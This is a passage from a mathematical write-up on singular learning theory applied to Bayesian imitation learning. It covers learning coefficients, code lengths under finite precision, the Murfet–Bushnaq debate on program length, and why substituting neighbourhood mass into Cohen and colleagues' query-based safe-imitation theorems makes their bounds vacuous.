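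The prior can also change the coefficient if its density is zero at the solution, whether the solution is singular or regular. For K = θ² and a prior density |θ| between −1 and 1, the neighbourhood mass is ε instead of the √ε that a uniform prior gives, so λ is 1 instead of d/2 = 1/2. Watanabe's upper bound of d/2 requires a prior that is positive at the solution.

### What the constant contains

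In the guarantee for a countable list of policies, ln(1/w) becomes

λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n + C.

The constant C accounts for everything about the mass that the exponent and multiplicity leave out, including the prior density along the solutions, how steeply K rises away from them, how far any flat directions extend, and how many separate copies of the solution there are. Each of these can be large in a network.

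Making K steeper has the same effect as adding data, because multiplying K by a factor a changes Z(n) into Z(an). In a model with 1,000 parameters, each with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, K could be the sum of the squared parameters for one solution and 10⁸ times that sum for another. Both solutions have λ = 500 and m = 1, but after 10⁸ actions the bound is about 9,300 nats for the shallow solution and 18,500 for the steep one. Their neighbourhood masses differ by a factor of e^9210, or 10^4000, at every small ε. Measuring λ cannot reveal this difference.

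Copies of a solution, by contrast, lower C. A hidden layer of 1,000 distinct units has 1000! orderings, all computing the same policy. If the prior treats the units alike, counting every ordering multiplies c by 1000! and lowers C by 5,912 nats. A local calculation leaves out this reduction because the ball around one trained network contains only one of the copies. But under a standard normal prior, moving a solution from distance 30 to distance 60 from the origin raises C by 1,350 nats.

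A prior weight w already included all of this. The exponent gives only the rate at which the penalty grows with n, so comparing two demonstrators by their coefficients is safe only when n is large enough for the difference in λ ln n to exceed the difference in C.

### Theorems for finite samples

The neighbourhood-mass bound gives a finite-sample result as soon as the mass has an explicit lower limit. If V(ε) ≥ aε^λ for every ε up to some ε₀, then choosing ε = λ/n gives

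regret ≤ λ ln(n/λ) + λ + ln(1/a), for every n ≥ λ/ε₀.

The difficulty lies in finding a and ε₀ for an actual network, and the published theorems mostly leave this open too.

Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that for a K in product form, Z(n) lies between two constants times n^(−λ)(ln n)^(m−1). The constants don't depend on n, but the theorem doesn't give their values. It covers only the unit cube with a power-law prior, which a corollary extends by an analytic factor. A general model must first be put into product form using Hironaka's coordinate changes, which introduce further constants. The paper also treats random data, under the simplifying assumption that all the rates are equal. In that case, the remainder becomes negligible if the fluctuations of the loss, suitably scaled, stay bounded in probability. The tanh network above satisfies the paper's conditions.

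They also show that a crude approximation is enough to recover λ. The reweighting of the prior that gives the best bound on regret is usually intractable because it makes the parameters dependent. When K has product form, reweightings that keep the parameters independent still achieve λ ln n plus a constant, losing at most the ln ln n term.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, bound a different quantity, the average excess risk of a parameter drawn from the posterior. Their Gibbs posterior weights each parameter by exp(−ω × total loss), where ω is a learning rate. The data are independent, and a moment condition with constants L and b limits how much the excess loss can vary relative to its mean. For ω below both 2/L and 1/(2b), the average excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

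2/((1 − ωL/2)ωn) × [λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n + ln(2/δ) + C₀].

C₀ is independent of n but depends on the prior, L and ω. For squared loss, with predictions between −B and B and noise of sub-Gaussian variance σ², L is 32B² + 4σ². With B = σ = 1, L is 36, and the factor in front reaches its minimum of 144/n at ω = 1/36. The ordinary Bayesian posterior for Gaussian noise with this variance has ω = ½, nine times the largest value the theorem allows. The result therefore applies to a learner that gives the data less weight, much like Zhang's posterior with a lowered likelihood power.

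The result for ReLU networks is more striking for imitation. If a small network computes the target function, then λ is at most half that network's parameter count, however large the learner's network is. This limit on λ comes from earlier work by Nagayasu and Watanabe. A target with 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output has 241 parameters, so λ is at most 120.5. With a million observations, B = σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the stated terms come to a squared error of 0.24. Replacing λ with half the parameter count of a million-parameter learner would give about 995. But the theorem also adds a constant that is independent only of n, and it doesn't specify how this constant grows with the learner's network.

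Their other example shows that the constant can matter more than λ ln n. In matrix completion, a learner fills in a matrix from a few noisy entries by writing it as a product of two thinner matrices. For a 1,000 × 20 matrix of true rank 2 and a learner that allows rank 10, their formula gives λ = 1,090, while half the parameter count is 5,100. With 20,000 observations, λ ln n is about 10,800. Part of the constant has order H²(d₁+d₂) ln(rd₁d₂(1+L)), where H is the allowed rank, r the true rank and d₁ × d₂ the size of the matrix. With L = 36, this expression is about 1.4 million, before an unspecified numerical factor. If that factor were 1, λ ln n would be larger only when ln n exceeded 1,300. The true constant may be much smaller, but the theorem as stated doesn't establish a useful bound here.

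For classification, Wang and Yang verify the moment condition only when every outcome has probability between τ and 1 − τ. This requirement excludes a deterministic demonstrator. L = 8/(τ(1−τ)) also grows as τ approaches 0, and is about 808 at τ = 0.01.

### Dependent actions

When a demonstrator's actions depend on what happened before, the upper bound still partly holds, but the divergence D(θ) over whole histories replaces nK(θ). If D(θ) is at most n times some fixed function of θ that obeys the volume law, the coefficient of that function bounds the regret. Without such a function, there may be no coefficient.

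*Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) extends the regular upper bound to dependent and changing data, including Markov chains, using the average Fisher matrix over the n steps. The theorem requires the curvature of the average divergence near the true parameter to vary continuously at a rate that doesn't depend on n, and the paper gives a counterexample in which this condition fails. In a button version of it, parameter θ gives a press the probability θ + aₜ(θ − ½)² at step t, capped at 1, and the demonstrator has θ = ½. If aₜ grows fast enough, the set of parameters that predict well collapses around ½, and the regret exceeds ½ ln n by an amount that grows without limit, even though the Fisher information at ½ is the same at every step and would suggest a regret of about ½ ln n.

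### Losses that are not analytic

If K is not analytic, the mass need not follow a power of ε. Lattimore and Hutter describe a model in which K = exp(−1/θ) for θ between 0 and 1, with the demonstrator at θ = 0, where every derivative of K vanishes. The neighbourhood mass is then 1/ln(1/ε), and regret grows only as ln ln n. The mass can also shrink faster than any power of ε. If K = 1/ln(1/θ) near zero, the mass is e^(−1/ε) for a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and the best bound is 2√n, or 200 nats for 10,000 actions.

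The standard theorem does not apply to ReLU networks because they have kinks, but the neighbourhood-mass bound still does. Some singular cases can be handled without algebraic geometry. For example, if K behaves like a sum of k-th powers of all d parameters, with k even, Lattimore and Hutter obtain (d/k) ln n from an ordinary Taylor expansion.

### Demonstrators outside the model

If no parameter reproduces the demonstrator, the regret also contains the linear term nK(θ₀). The free energy formula can still describe the remaining terms, but we must then assume the variance condition separately. This condition requires the expected square of the log probability ratio between θ₀ and θ to be at most a constant times K(θ) − K(θ₀). It implies that all best-fitting parameters give the same predictions, which Watanabe assumes explicitly in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely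 Applicable Information Criterion* (2010).

The variance condition fails for an imitator whose model of the button allows any probability except those strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, when the demonstrator presses it half the time. The probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 fit equally well on average but make different predictions. Over 10,000 actions, the difference between their total losses has a standard deviation of 41 nats, while λ ln n is only 9.2. The mixture puts most of its weight on whichever has the lower loss so far, so its expected loss is about 16 nats lower than the formula predicts. The resolvability bound still holds, since it concerns expectations, but λ ln n no longer describes the actual excess. For networks trained on real data, Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the variance condition is.

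## Turning parameter volume back into a weight: codes and finite precision

In the regret bound, the neighbourhood mass at ε ≈ 1/n replaces the prior weight, but it belongs to a region of parameter space and not to a single policy. Rounding policies to a list of representatives turns this mass back into a weight. Each representative stands for all the policies within a small KL divergence of it, and its weight can be the prior mass of the parameters around it. The λ ln n penalty is preserved if the list becomes finer as n grows, but the penalty eventually stops growing if the computer's number format fixes the list in advance.

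### A grid that gets finer with the data

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, construct the finer list as a code. A sender wants to transmit n actions to a receiver who has the same network architecture. A policy that gives the actions probability p provides a code for them of length −ln p nats. The sender first names a policy, which takes ln(1/w) nats for a policy of weight w, and then sends the actions in that policy's code. The redundancy of this two-part code is its total length minus the length needed if both sides already knew the demonstrator's policy.

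The two sides agree on a grid, a finite set of policies such that every policy the network can compute lies within KL divergence a/n of one of them, for some constant a. Each grid policy's weight is the share of parameter volume that predicts within about that tolerance of it. (The regions can overlap, so the grid points have to be spaced carefully for the weights to sum to roughly one.) The sender finds the policy that fits the data best and names the nearest grid policy. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the redundancy is then

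λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n + Oₚ(1),

which has the same leading terms as the free energy formula. A Bayes mixture over the grid with the same weights does at least as well on every history, because the mixture sums over all the grid policies and the two-part code uses only one.

A spacing of order 1/n balances the length of the code that names a policy against the loss from rounding. Suppose the imitator models the demonstrator as pressing the button with a fixed probability, with a uniform prior between 0.1 and 0.9, and the true probability is one half. For n = 10,000 actions, the code lengths and rounding losses are as follows.

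| Tolerance in KL | Weight of the grid policy | Nats to name it | Largest rounding loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/n | 0.18 | 1.7 | 100 |
| 1/n | 0.018 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 1/n² | 0.00018 | 8.6 | 0.0001 |

Refining the grid from 1/n to 1/n² lengthens the name by 4.6 nats and improves the fit by at most one. Because the data are random, the best-fitting policy already differs from the demonstrator by about 1/n per action, so the extra digits would mostly record noise. Making the grid coarser by a factor g shortens the name by only λ ln g nats but can worsen the fit by about g nats.

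In a singular model, the weights of different grid policies shrink at different rates as the tolerance tightens. Suppose an imitator's predictions depend on its parameter θ only through θ², with θ uniform between −1 and 1, and the divergence from a demonstrator with value s is (θ² − s)². At a tolerance of 1/10,000, the demonstrator with s = 0 has weight 0.1 and the one with s = 0.25 has weight 0.02. At a tolerance of 1/100,000,000, the weights are 0.01 and 0.0002. Naming the first demonstrator therefore takes 2.3 nats at the looser tolerance and 4.6 at the tighter one, while naming the second takes 3.9 and 8.5.

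These weights depend on n, so the sender and receiver must know n in advance. They can avoid this by combining the grids for n = 2, 4, 8 and so on into a single countable list, giving the k-th grid a total positive weight of 1/(k(k+1)). For a billion actions, the choice of grid adds only 6.8 nats. But the demonstrator's policy is usually on none of the grids. The loss from any fixed grid policy therefore grows in proportion to n, so the best choice keeps moving to finer grids, and the penalty still grows as λ ln n.

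### What the code assumes

The theorem assumes a finite set of possible outcomes, independent observations and a demonstrator that the network can reproduce exactly. It also assumes the usual conditions of singular learning theory, such as a compact parameter space and an analytic loss. Finally, every policy must give every outcome at least some fixed probability τ > 0, which excludes a deterministic demonstrator.

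The proof needs τ because the weight measures volume around a grid policy, while λ describes the volume around the demonstrator. Because KL divergence is not a distance, two policies close to a third can in general be far from each other. When all probabilities are at least τ, KL divergence is within a factor of about 1/τ of the squared distance between the probability vectors, so the two volumes are comparable. Replacing one volume with the other can add about λ ln(1/τ) nats, which is included in the constant.

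For language models this constant could be large. With 50,000 possible tokens (the pieces of words that a model predicts), τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so ln(1/τ) is at least 10.8. For comparison, ln n is 20.7 after a billion observations.

Urdshals and colleagues say that assuming independence is a severe weakness for language, and suggest treating each chunk of text that fills the model's context window as one observation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and chunks of 2,048 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰⁴⁸ possible observations, and ln(1/τ) is at least 22,000. The true constant may be far smaller, but the proof does not show that λ ln n is the larger part of the redundancy at any realistic n.

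### A grid fixed by the number format

Because a computer stores each parameter in finitely many bits, every policy that a network can compute has a positive weight under a uniform prior. This weight doesn't depend on n, so the original log(1/w) bound applies again.

A 16-bit parameter has 65,536 settings. If matching the demonstrator requires one exact setting, that parameter adds at most 16 · ln 2 = 11.1 nats to the log inverse prior weight, however many actions the imitator observes. In the continuous theory, a regular parameter instead adds ½ ln n after n observed actions, ignoring constants, and this reaches 11.1 nats only when n is about 4.3 billion.

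| Bits per parameter | Most that an exact setting can cost, in nats | n at which ½ ln n reaches this |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 256 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 65,536 |
| 16 | 11.1 | 4.3 billion |
| 32 | 22.2 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

So the continuous formula describes a network with 16-bit parameters well at moderate n, but with 4-bit parameters it overstates the penalty after a few hundred observations. Singular parameters stay below the ceiling for longer. In the θ² example with s = 0, the penalty grows as ¼ ln n and would reach the 16-bit ceiling of 11.1 nats only at 1.8 × 10¹⁹ observations.

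For a whole network, the ceiling is ln(1/V(0)), where V(0) is now the fraction of settings that reproduce the demonstrator exactly. If only 10,000 of a million 16-bit parameters must be exact and the others can take any value, the ceiling is 111,000 nats, compared with 11.1 million if all must be exact.

The ceiling exists only if the demonstrator's policy is on the grid. Suppose the demonstrator presses the button with probability 1/3, and the imitator can represent only multiples of 1/65,536. The nearest setting is off by 5 × 10⁻⁶, which adds 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ nats to the expected loss per action. After 4.3 billion actions the total is 0.25 nats, but after a trillion it is 58. At that point ½ ln n is 13.8, so this imitator does worse than one with a continuous parameter.

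Finite precision also suggests a way to read the coefficient as a number of bits. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that rounding a trained network's parameters raises its loss by no more than ε as long as a cell of the rounding grid has no more volume than the neighbourhood V(ε). By this argument, each parameter needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits, and they compare this relation with measurements on language models. But a cell can meet the volume condition without fitting inside the neighbourhood. For K = θ₁² on a square and ε = 0.0001, the condition allows cells 0.1 wide. Such a cell extends 0.05 from the solution, where K is 0.0025, or 25 times the tolerance. An ordinary rounding scheme may therefore need many more bits than λ suggests.

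### The exchange between Murfet and Bushnaq

A finite grid has positive weights, but those weights do not necessarily favour short programs. Lucius Bushnaq and Daniel Murfet argued about this in the comments on Bushnaq's 2025 post *Proof idea*. The post sketches a proof that Bayesian learning on transformers or recurrent networks, with a uniform prior over the parameters, is a form of Solomonoff induction restricted to programs with limited length, running time and memory.

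Murfet objects that program length appears in the log(1/w) bound only if someone puts it into the weights. With continuous parameters, even a prior based on program length would affect only the constant term of the regret. The larger term, λ ln n, also depends on the demonstrator, and Murfet sees no clear reason to care mainly about the smaller one. He thinks program length is central to Solomonoff's theory only because the theory uses a countable list.

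He accepts that computers have finite precision. At large enough n, the posterior can distinguish neighbouring floating-point numbers. Well below that n, he argues, treating the parameters as continuous is no more controversial than describing sound in a solid with differential equations.

Murfet sees a connection between λ and description length. Suppose we have parameters whose loss is within 0.1 nats of a minimum and want parameters within 0.0001. We must halve the error about ten times, and each halving takes about λ bits, so for λ = 100 the refinement takes about 1,000 bits. This count leaves out the bits needed for the first approximation, which may be most of the description.

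Bushnaq replies that a uniform prior already favours short programs, so program length doesn't have to be built into it. Suppose a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, receives a random string of 100 bits. If the demonstrator's program takes up the first 20 bits, the machine never reads the other 80, so 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings run that program. Its total weight is therefore 2⁻²⁰, the same as under Solomonoff's prior.

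To carry this over to a transformer, Bushnaq lets the network run repeatedly on its own output. Some of its layers simulate a universal machine and the others store the program. A shorter program leaves more of the storage parameters unused, so more settings of the network compute the same policy. For a demonstrator that the network can reproduce exactly, he gives the bound

regret ≤ f ln 2 · [S + (9/2 + 5r/2) · ℓ] + O(1).

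Here f is the number of bits per parameter, S is the number of parameters needed for the simulator, r is the number of values the transformer passes from layer to layer, and ℓ is the length in bits of the demonstrator's shortest program on the simulated machine. There is no ln n term, as expected for finite precision.

The bound is far weaker than Solomonoff's. With r = 512 and f = 16, each bit of the program adds about 14,200 nats to the bound, compared with 0.69 in Solomonoff's. For a 20-bit program, this comes to 285,000 nats plus the simulator's term, compared with 13.9 nats. Bushnaq attributes this to his inefficient way of storing programs and thinks the factor (9/2 + 5r/2) could be reduced to 1, but he had no proof.

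For continuous parameters, he expects ½ ln n to replace f ln 2. The number of parameters that must hold a particular value would then appear where λ usually does. Both agree that this makes program length an upper bound on the coefficient, and Bushnaq concedes that his post's description of λ as "(sort of)" program length is somewhat misleading. He adds that the bound needs a constant factor and an extra term for the simulator. The coefficient can also be smaller than the bound, since a network may have easier ways to predict well than simulating a computer.

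### How a program's length limits its coefficient

*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) had already proved a bound of this kind for Turing machines. A Turing machine has a table with one rule for each combination of internal state and symbol read. Each rule specifies the symbol to write, the state to enter, and whether to move left, move right or stay. The paper replaces each of these three entries with a probability distribution to obtain a continuous model. The simulator draws a fresh sample from an entry's distribution each time it consults that entry.

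With M states and N symbols, the table has MN rules, and each rule has M + N free parameters. Suppose some machine computes the target function with only M′ states and N′ symbols. It never consults the remaining rules, so their parameters can take any value without changing the output. At most M′N′(M+N) parameters have to be fixed, and the coefficient is at most half that number:

λ ≤ ½ (M+N) · M′N′.

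The best bound comes from the machine with the smallest M′N′, which the paper uses as its measure of program length. A model that allows 20 states and 10 symbols has 6,000 parameters, so parameter counting gives λ ≤ 3,000. For a function that needs only two states and three symbols, the theorem gives λ ≤ 90. The factor M + N remains because each entry the machine uses must be chosen correctly from all the alternatives the model allows.

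The theorem's bound can also be loose. One of the paper's tasks is to decide whether a string of As and Bs contains an A, using a model with two states, three symbols and 30 parameters. For a machine that uses all the states and symbols, the theorem gives a bound of 15, which is no better than d/2. The paper also finds a 14-dimensional family of exact solutions, which lowers the bound to ½(30 − 14) = 8. Rough estimates of λ from posterior samples range from 3.2 to 8.1, depending on the string length and sampling temperature.

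Murfet and Bushnaq disagreed about how close λ comes to program length. Murfet expects λ to be well below program length, partly because of error correction. *Simple versus short*, a post he cites, makes the more general point that the preference for simple models in Bayesian statistics is not just a preference for short descriptions.

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, study the mechanism in the noisy Turing machines. If the simulator misreads one table entry with probability θ, and a single misreading makes the output wrong, the error probability is θ, the divergence scales as θ², and the entry adds ½ to λ. If the program instead reads the entry three times and takes a majority vote, the output is wrong only if at least two of the readings are wrong. The error probability is about 3θ², the divergence scales as θ⁴, and the entry adds only ¼. Voting requires extra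 code, so a longer program can have a more degenerate solution. Murfet and Troiani conclude that programs that compute the same function can have different coefficients, and that with enough data the posterior favours the one with the smaller coefficient.

Program length can also appear in the constant instead of the coefficient. Bushnaq notes that a single real-valued parameter can store any number of bits. If its binary digits hold a program of k bits and the network's output depends smoothly on it, the prior mass near the right value is roughly 2⁻ᵏ√ε. The coefficient is then ½ for every k, and the constant includes k ln 2. For a program of 1,000 bits that term is 693 nats, while ½ ln n is 10.4 nats after a billion observations. Murfet and Troiani expect that the lower-order terms may play a significant role in program synthesis, and describe the coefficient as a starting point.

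### The later write-up

Bushnaq published a longer post, *From SLT to AIT*, in September 2025. It proves the bound for programs with limited time and memory, and a version of the neighbourhood-mass bound for networks, but not the claim that was supposed to connect the two. In December he added a note to *Proof idea* saying that it contained many mistakes and that a newer post had superseded it.

Bushnaq counts only parameters whose log probabilities stay within ε of a reference policy's on every possible input, whereas the learning coefficient uses an average over the training inputs. In the driving example, parameters that make the car steer into a wall outside the lane would no longer count. The bound therefore holds for any sequence of inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

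This makes the mass smaller and the penalty larger. The original post guessed the opposite, which Bushnaq corrected in a later edit. The mass can even be zero. For example, if the output is a logistic function of θx and x can be any real number, any change in θ produces arbitrarily large differences in log probability as x varies. Restricting the inputs to those the imitator could plausibly receive makes the mass larger again. The post leaves open whether this mass follows a power law with its own coefficient.

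Two conjectures linking networks and programs remain open. The first is that induction over programs predicts as well as any given network, up to a penalty for describing that network. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, since a computer can simulate a network to any precision. The second is that Bayesian learning on a network predicts as well as any short program, up to a penalty for the program's length and for simulating a computer. He expects this to fail for some architectures, such as polynomials, and he tried and failed to prove it for transformers.

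The obstacle is that the unused storage is not completely free to vary, as Bushnaq explains in a comment. A large negative bias can keep an unused neuron from firing, but the neuron's other weights can then vary only while they are too small to overcome the bias. If a million unused neurons each keep 90 percent of their possible settings, the weight of the policy falls by a factor of about e^105,000. All the constructions he tried left a factor above 1 in front of the program length, though he had not tried recurrent networks. A uniform prior over strings provably favours short programs, but there is still no published proof of the matching bound for a uniform prior over a transformer's parameters.

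Other researchers have connected program length to networks by choosing the prior or the training objective. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) uses a correspondence between transformer weights and Turing machines to derive objectives with asymptotic compression guarantees. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that ordinary weight-norm minimization is already a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. A small norm means a high density under a Gaussian prior, which lowers the constant C and leaves λ unchanged.

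## What happens when the substitute enters published imitation guarantees

Substituting λ ln n for log(1/w) works for regret because the regret bound depends on w only through its logarithm. An imitator that acts for itself needs a stronger guarantee, and the one Cohen and colleagues proved contains powers of 1/w. If w shrinks with n, those powers soon exceed trivial limits.

### An imitator that asks for help

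The imitator starts from a countable list of policies with prior weights, and it updates the weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose. At each step it ranks the policies by posterior weight and includes a policy in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies above it. The designer fixes α, between 0 and 1, in advance. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one. With the remaining probability, q, the imitator queries the demonstrator, who picks the action.

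Suppose three policies have posterior weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The second policy passes because 0.3 is more than 0.2 · 0.9, and the third fails because 0.1 is less than 0.2 · 1. If the first two turn left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 and otherwise turn right, the imitator turns left with probability 0.7, turns right with probability 0.1, and queries with probability 0.2.

Let A be the number of possible actions, w the prior weight of the demonstrator's policy, and

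S = A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

By Theorem 1, the expected sum of q³ over an unlimited future is at most S, so the imitator may query the demonstrator infinitely often, but it must do so more and more rarely.

Theorem 2 shows that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the top set contains the demonstrator's policy at every step. While it does, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The proof uses the inverse of that policy's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w and does not rise in expectation, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w.

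Theorems 4 and 5 compare whole histories. They assume that the environment responds to an action the same way regardless of who chose it, and they apply when the top set always contains the demonstrator's policy. If α is far below w, Theorem 4 limits the KL divergence of the imitator's histories from the demonstrator's over t steps to about S^(1/3) · t^(2/3), so the divergence per step tends to zero as t grows.

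Theorem 5 covers disasters. If an event has probability P when the demonstrator always acts, then its probability with the imitator in charge is at most

t²S / (27 W(z)³), where z³ = t²S/(27P).

W is the Lambert function, defined by W(z) · e^(W(z)) = z. The bound tends to zero slowly as P tends to zero, and it is below 1 only if P is below exp(−(t²S)^(1/3)).

Theorem 2 guarantees nothing unless α is below w, so S grows at least as fast as w⁻⁴ as w shrinks. Cohen and colleagues call this quartic dependence a weakness. They advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w but have no general method for estimating w. For the demonstrator with w = 2⁻²⁰, two actions and α = w/100, S is 5.8 × 10³¹, whereas log(1/w) is 13.9.

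The powers of α arise because the imitator relies on individual policies. The proof first shows that the average of the top k policies converges to the demonstrator, with a total squared error of order 1/w. It then recovers the k-th policy by subtracting the average of the top k − 1 from the average of the top k, which can multiply the error by 1/α, or 1/α² after squaring. The top set can have up to 1/α members, which contributes the third factor of 1/α.

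The algorithm can perform far better than the theorem guarantees. In a toy example, the imitator learns to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. There are 531,441 candidate policies, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator made about 487 queries on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. If the prior is uniform, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

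### The substitution

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, puts the neighbourhood mass into the theorems of Cohen and colleagues. It leaves aside, for now, whether their proofs would still hold. Let w be the weight whose log(1/w) equals the mixture's penalty over n actions. If we drop the constant and the ln ln n term, w = n^(−λ). Since α must be smaller than w, S is more than 24A · n^(4λ).

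Since q is a probability, the sum of q³ over n steps cannot exceed n. Theorem 1 therefore gives no useful bound when λ is above ¼, and even a model with one regular parameter has λ = ½.

Theorems 4 and 5 both fail once λ exceeds ¼, because they rely on a term that grows as n^(2/3 + 4λ/3), which is then faster than linear. The imitator's total probability for any action, including actions that result from queries, is at most 1 + q times the demonstrator's. Since q is at most 1, the divergence over n steps is at most n ln 2, which is smaller than Theorem 4's bound for large n. Likewise, the probability of a disaster is at most 2ⁿ · P, which is below 1 if P is below exp(−n ln 2). Theorem 5 requires P to be below the exponential of minus the faster-growing term, which is a stricter condition for large n.

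| λ | Mixture penalty λ ln n for n = 10⁶, in nats | n^(4λ) for n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 251 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 10⁶ |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 10¹² |
| 2 | 27.6 | 10⁴⁸ |
| 100 | 1,382 | 10²⁴⁰⁰ |

For λ = 2 and a million actions, the plain mixture bound is about 28 nats plus a constant, which is a useful limit if the constant is moderate. The query bound is at least 10⁴⁸, which is uninformative because the sum it bounds cannot exceed a million. The constants matter even when λ is below ¼. With λ = 0.2, two actions and α = w/100, S falls below n only after about 2.5 × 10³⁸ steps.

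Theorem 2 keeps its form after the substitution because it depends only on the ratio of α to w, but the designer now has to know λ very accurately. For a failure probability δ, the proper α is δ · n^(−λ), so an error of Δ in λ changes α by a factor of n^Δ. After a million actions, an error of ½ changes α by a factor of 1,000. If the estimate of λ is too low, α is too large, and the failure bound rises from δ to δ · n^Δ. With δ = 1%, underestimating λ by ⅓ raises the bound to 1, which guarantees nothing. Overestimating λ by ½ makes S 10⁹ times larger.

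The same error of ½ changes the stated mixture bound by only 6.9 nats, and it doesn't change the mixture's predictions, because running the mixture doesn't require a value for λ. In a network with λ = 100, keeping the error below ⅓ requires estimating λ to within a third of one percent. Leaving out the constant C also changes α by a factor of e^C. For the two 1,000-parameter solutions with equal coefficients but different steepness, the proper values of α differ by a factor of about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰.

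### Where the proofs break

The first difficulty is that every individual setting of a continuous network has zero posterior weight, so the settings can't be ranked by weight. Taken literally, the definition of the top set admits every policy, since zero is at least α times zero. In the button example, the lowest probability of each action over all θ is then zero, so the imitator always queries. Ranking by posterior density gives an order, but the order depends on the coordinates, because describing the same policies by θ² instead of θ changes their densities by different factors.

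A volume-weighted grid supplies weights but usually doesn't include the demonstrator, whereas Cohen and colleagues assume exact realizability and leave approximate versions to later work. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what can fail without that assumption. The learner considers only two biased coins, one favouring heads as much as the other favours tails, and the real coin is fair. The logarithm of the ratio of the two posterior weights is then a random walk, so each weight comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and no fixed α keeps either coin in the top set forever.

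A grid with tolerance 1/n postpones this problem until after the horizon n, but the safety argument also requires that the imitator give no action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Suppose the demonstrator presses the button half the time. The nearest grid policy can overestimate the probability of a press by a factor of 1 + √(2/n). Over a million steps, these factors can multiply to e^1,400 for a single history. Tightening the tolerance to 1/n² reduces the product to about 4, but it also changes the weight to n^(−2λ), which makes Theorem 1 vacuous for λ above ⅛. If the demonstrator never takes some action and the grid policy sometimes does, no finite factor bounds the ratio of their probabilities.

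The weight also depends on a horizon that the designer must choose in advance, whereas the original Theorem 1 covers an unlimited future with a single α. If the grid suits a million actions and the imitator observes a hundred million, the nearest grid policy may fall 100 nats behind the demonstrator instead of 1, and its posterior weight could drop by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. The designer could restart with a finer grid whenever n doubles, but each restart needs a smaller α and adds a new chance of failure.

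Finally, the formula λ ln n assumes independent observations, but this imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries, which it does when its leading policies disagree. The divergence D(θ) over whole histories allows for dependence. However, α influences which histories occur and which steps the imitator learns from, so the relevant mass depends on α as well as on the demonstrator and the prior.

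*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. It proves that the local learning coefficient of the regret function governs how a generalized posterior concentrates. Regret there measures the policy's performance rather than its log loss, and the amount of data is the number of trajectories. In the setting of Cohen and colleagues, however, the environment never resets, so the imitator's entire run is a single trajectory.

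### Ranking regions instead of policies

One repair could be to divide the policies into regions, or cells, and rank those. Each cell has a positive posterior weight, which is the total weight of the parameters in it. The imitator could then take each action with the lowest probability that any parameter in any top cell assigns to it. If the demonstrator's cell is in the top set, the imitator again never chooses an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, with no error from rounding. However, it keeps querying. If the cells in the button example are 0.01 wide, it queries on at least 1% of steps forever.

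Theorem 2 carries over only in part. If nature draws the demonstrator at random from the prior within a cell, the average over the cell is the true distribution of the data, and the original proof works with the cell's prior mass as w and no dependence on n. But for a particular demonstrator, the neighbourhood-mass argument gives the cell a guaranteed posterior weight only of order n^(−λ). Bengio and colleagues point to the same gap in their convergence proof, which extends a result for demonstrators drawn from the prior to a particular demonstrator by giving it positive weight. A result about random demonstrators may therefore miss the singular ones, as Haussler and Opper's lower bound did.

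The cells also have to group parameters by their predictions, because a small cell in parameter space would leave out the prior mass of all the other orderings of a layer's units.

Even so, the substituted bounds may be vacuous mostly because the proof is loose. The button example suggests this when the demonstrator presses half the time, the grid is for a million steps, w = 10⁻³ and α = 10⁻⁵. The top set contains roughly the grid policies whose log loss on the queried actions is within ln(1/α) = 11.5 nats of the best. After k queries, the press probabilities of these policies span a range of about √(23/k), which is also the query probability. Over a million steps, this gives about 37,000 queries and a sum of q³ of around 200, while Theorem 1's bound on that sum is 4.8 × 10¹⁹. This is a rough calculation, not a theorem, and it applies to independent actions.

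Earlier work on prediction with the single most probable model also suggests that the answer depends on the kind of demonstrator. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) compares this method with the Bayes mixture. The mixture's total squared error is at most ln(1/w), while the single model's can be of order 1/w, even when every candidate is a coin with a fixed bias. The paper also gives mild conditions on the prior under which the single model does about as well as the mixture.

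*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* describes one of the bad cases, a list of coins whose biases approach one half, with the gap halving each time. The error at step n falls as 1/n for about 2^(1/w) steps, so the total error reaches 1/w only after about that many steps. With w = 1/1000, that is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, while the sum of 1/n over the first million steps is only about 14. But *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* gives an example outside the coin setting in which the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

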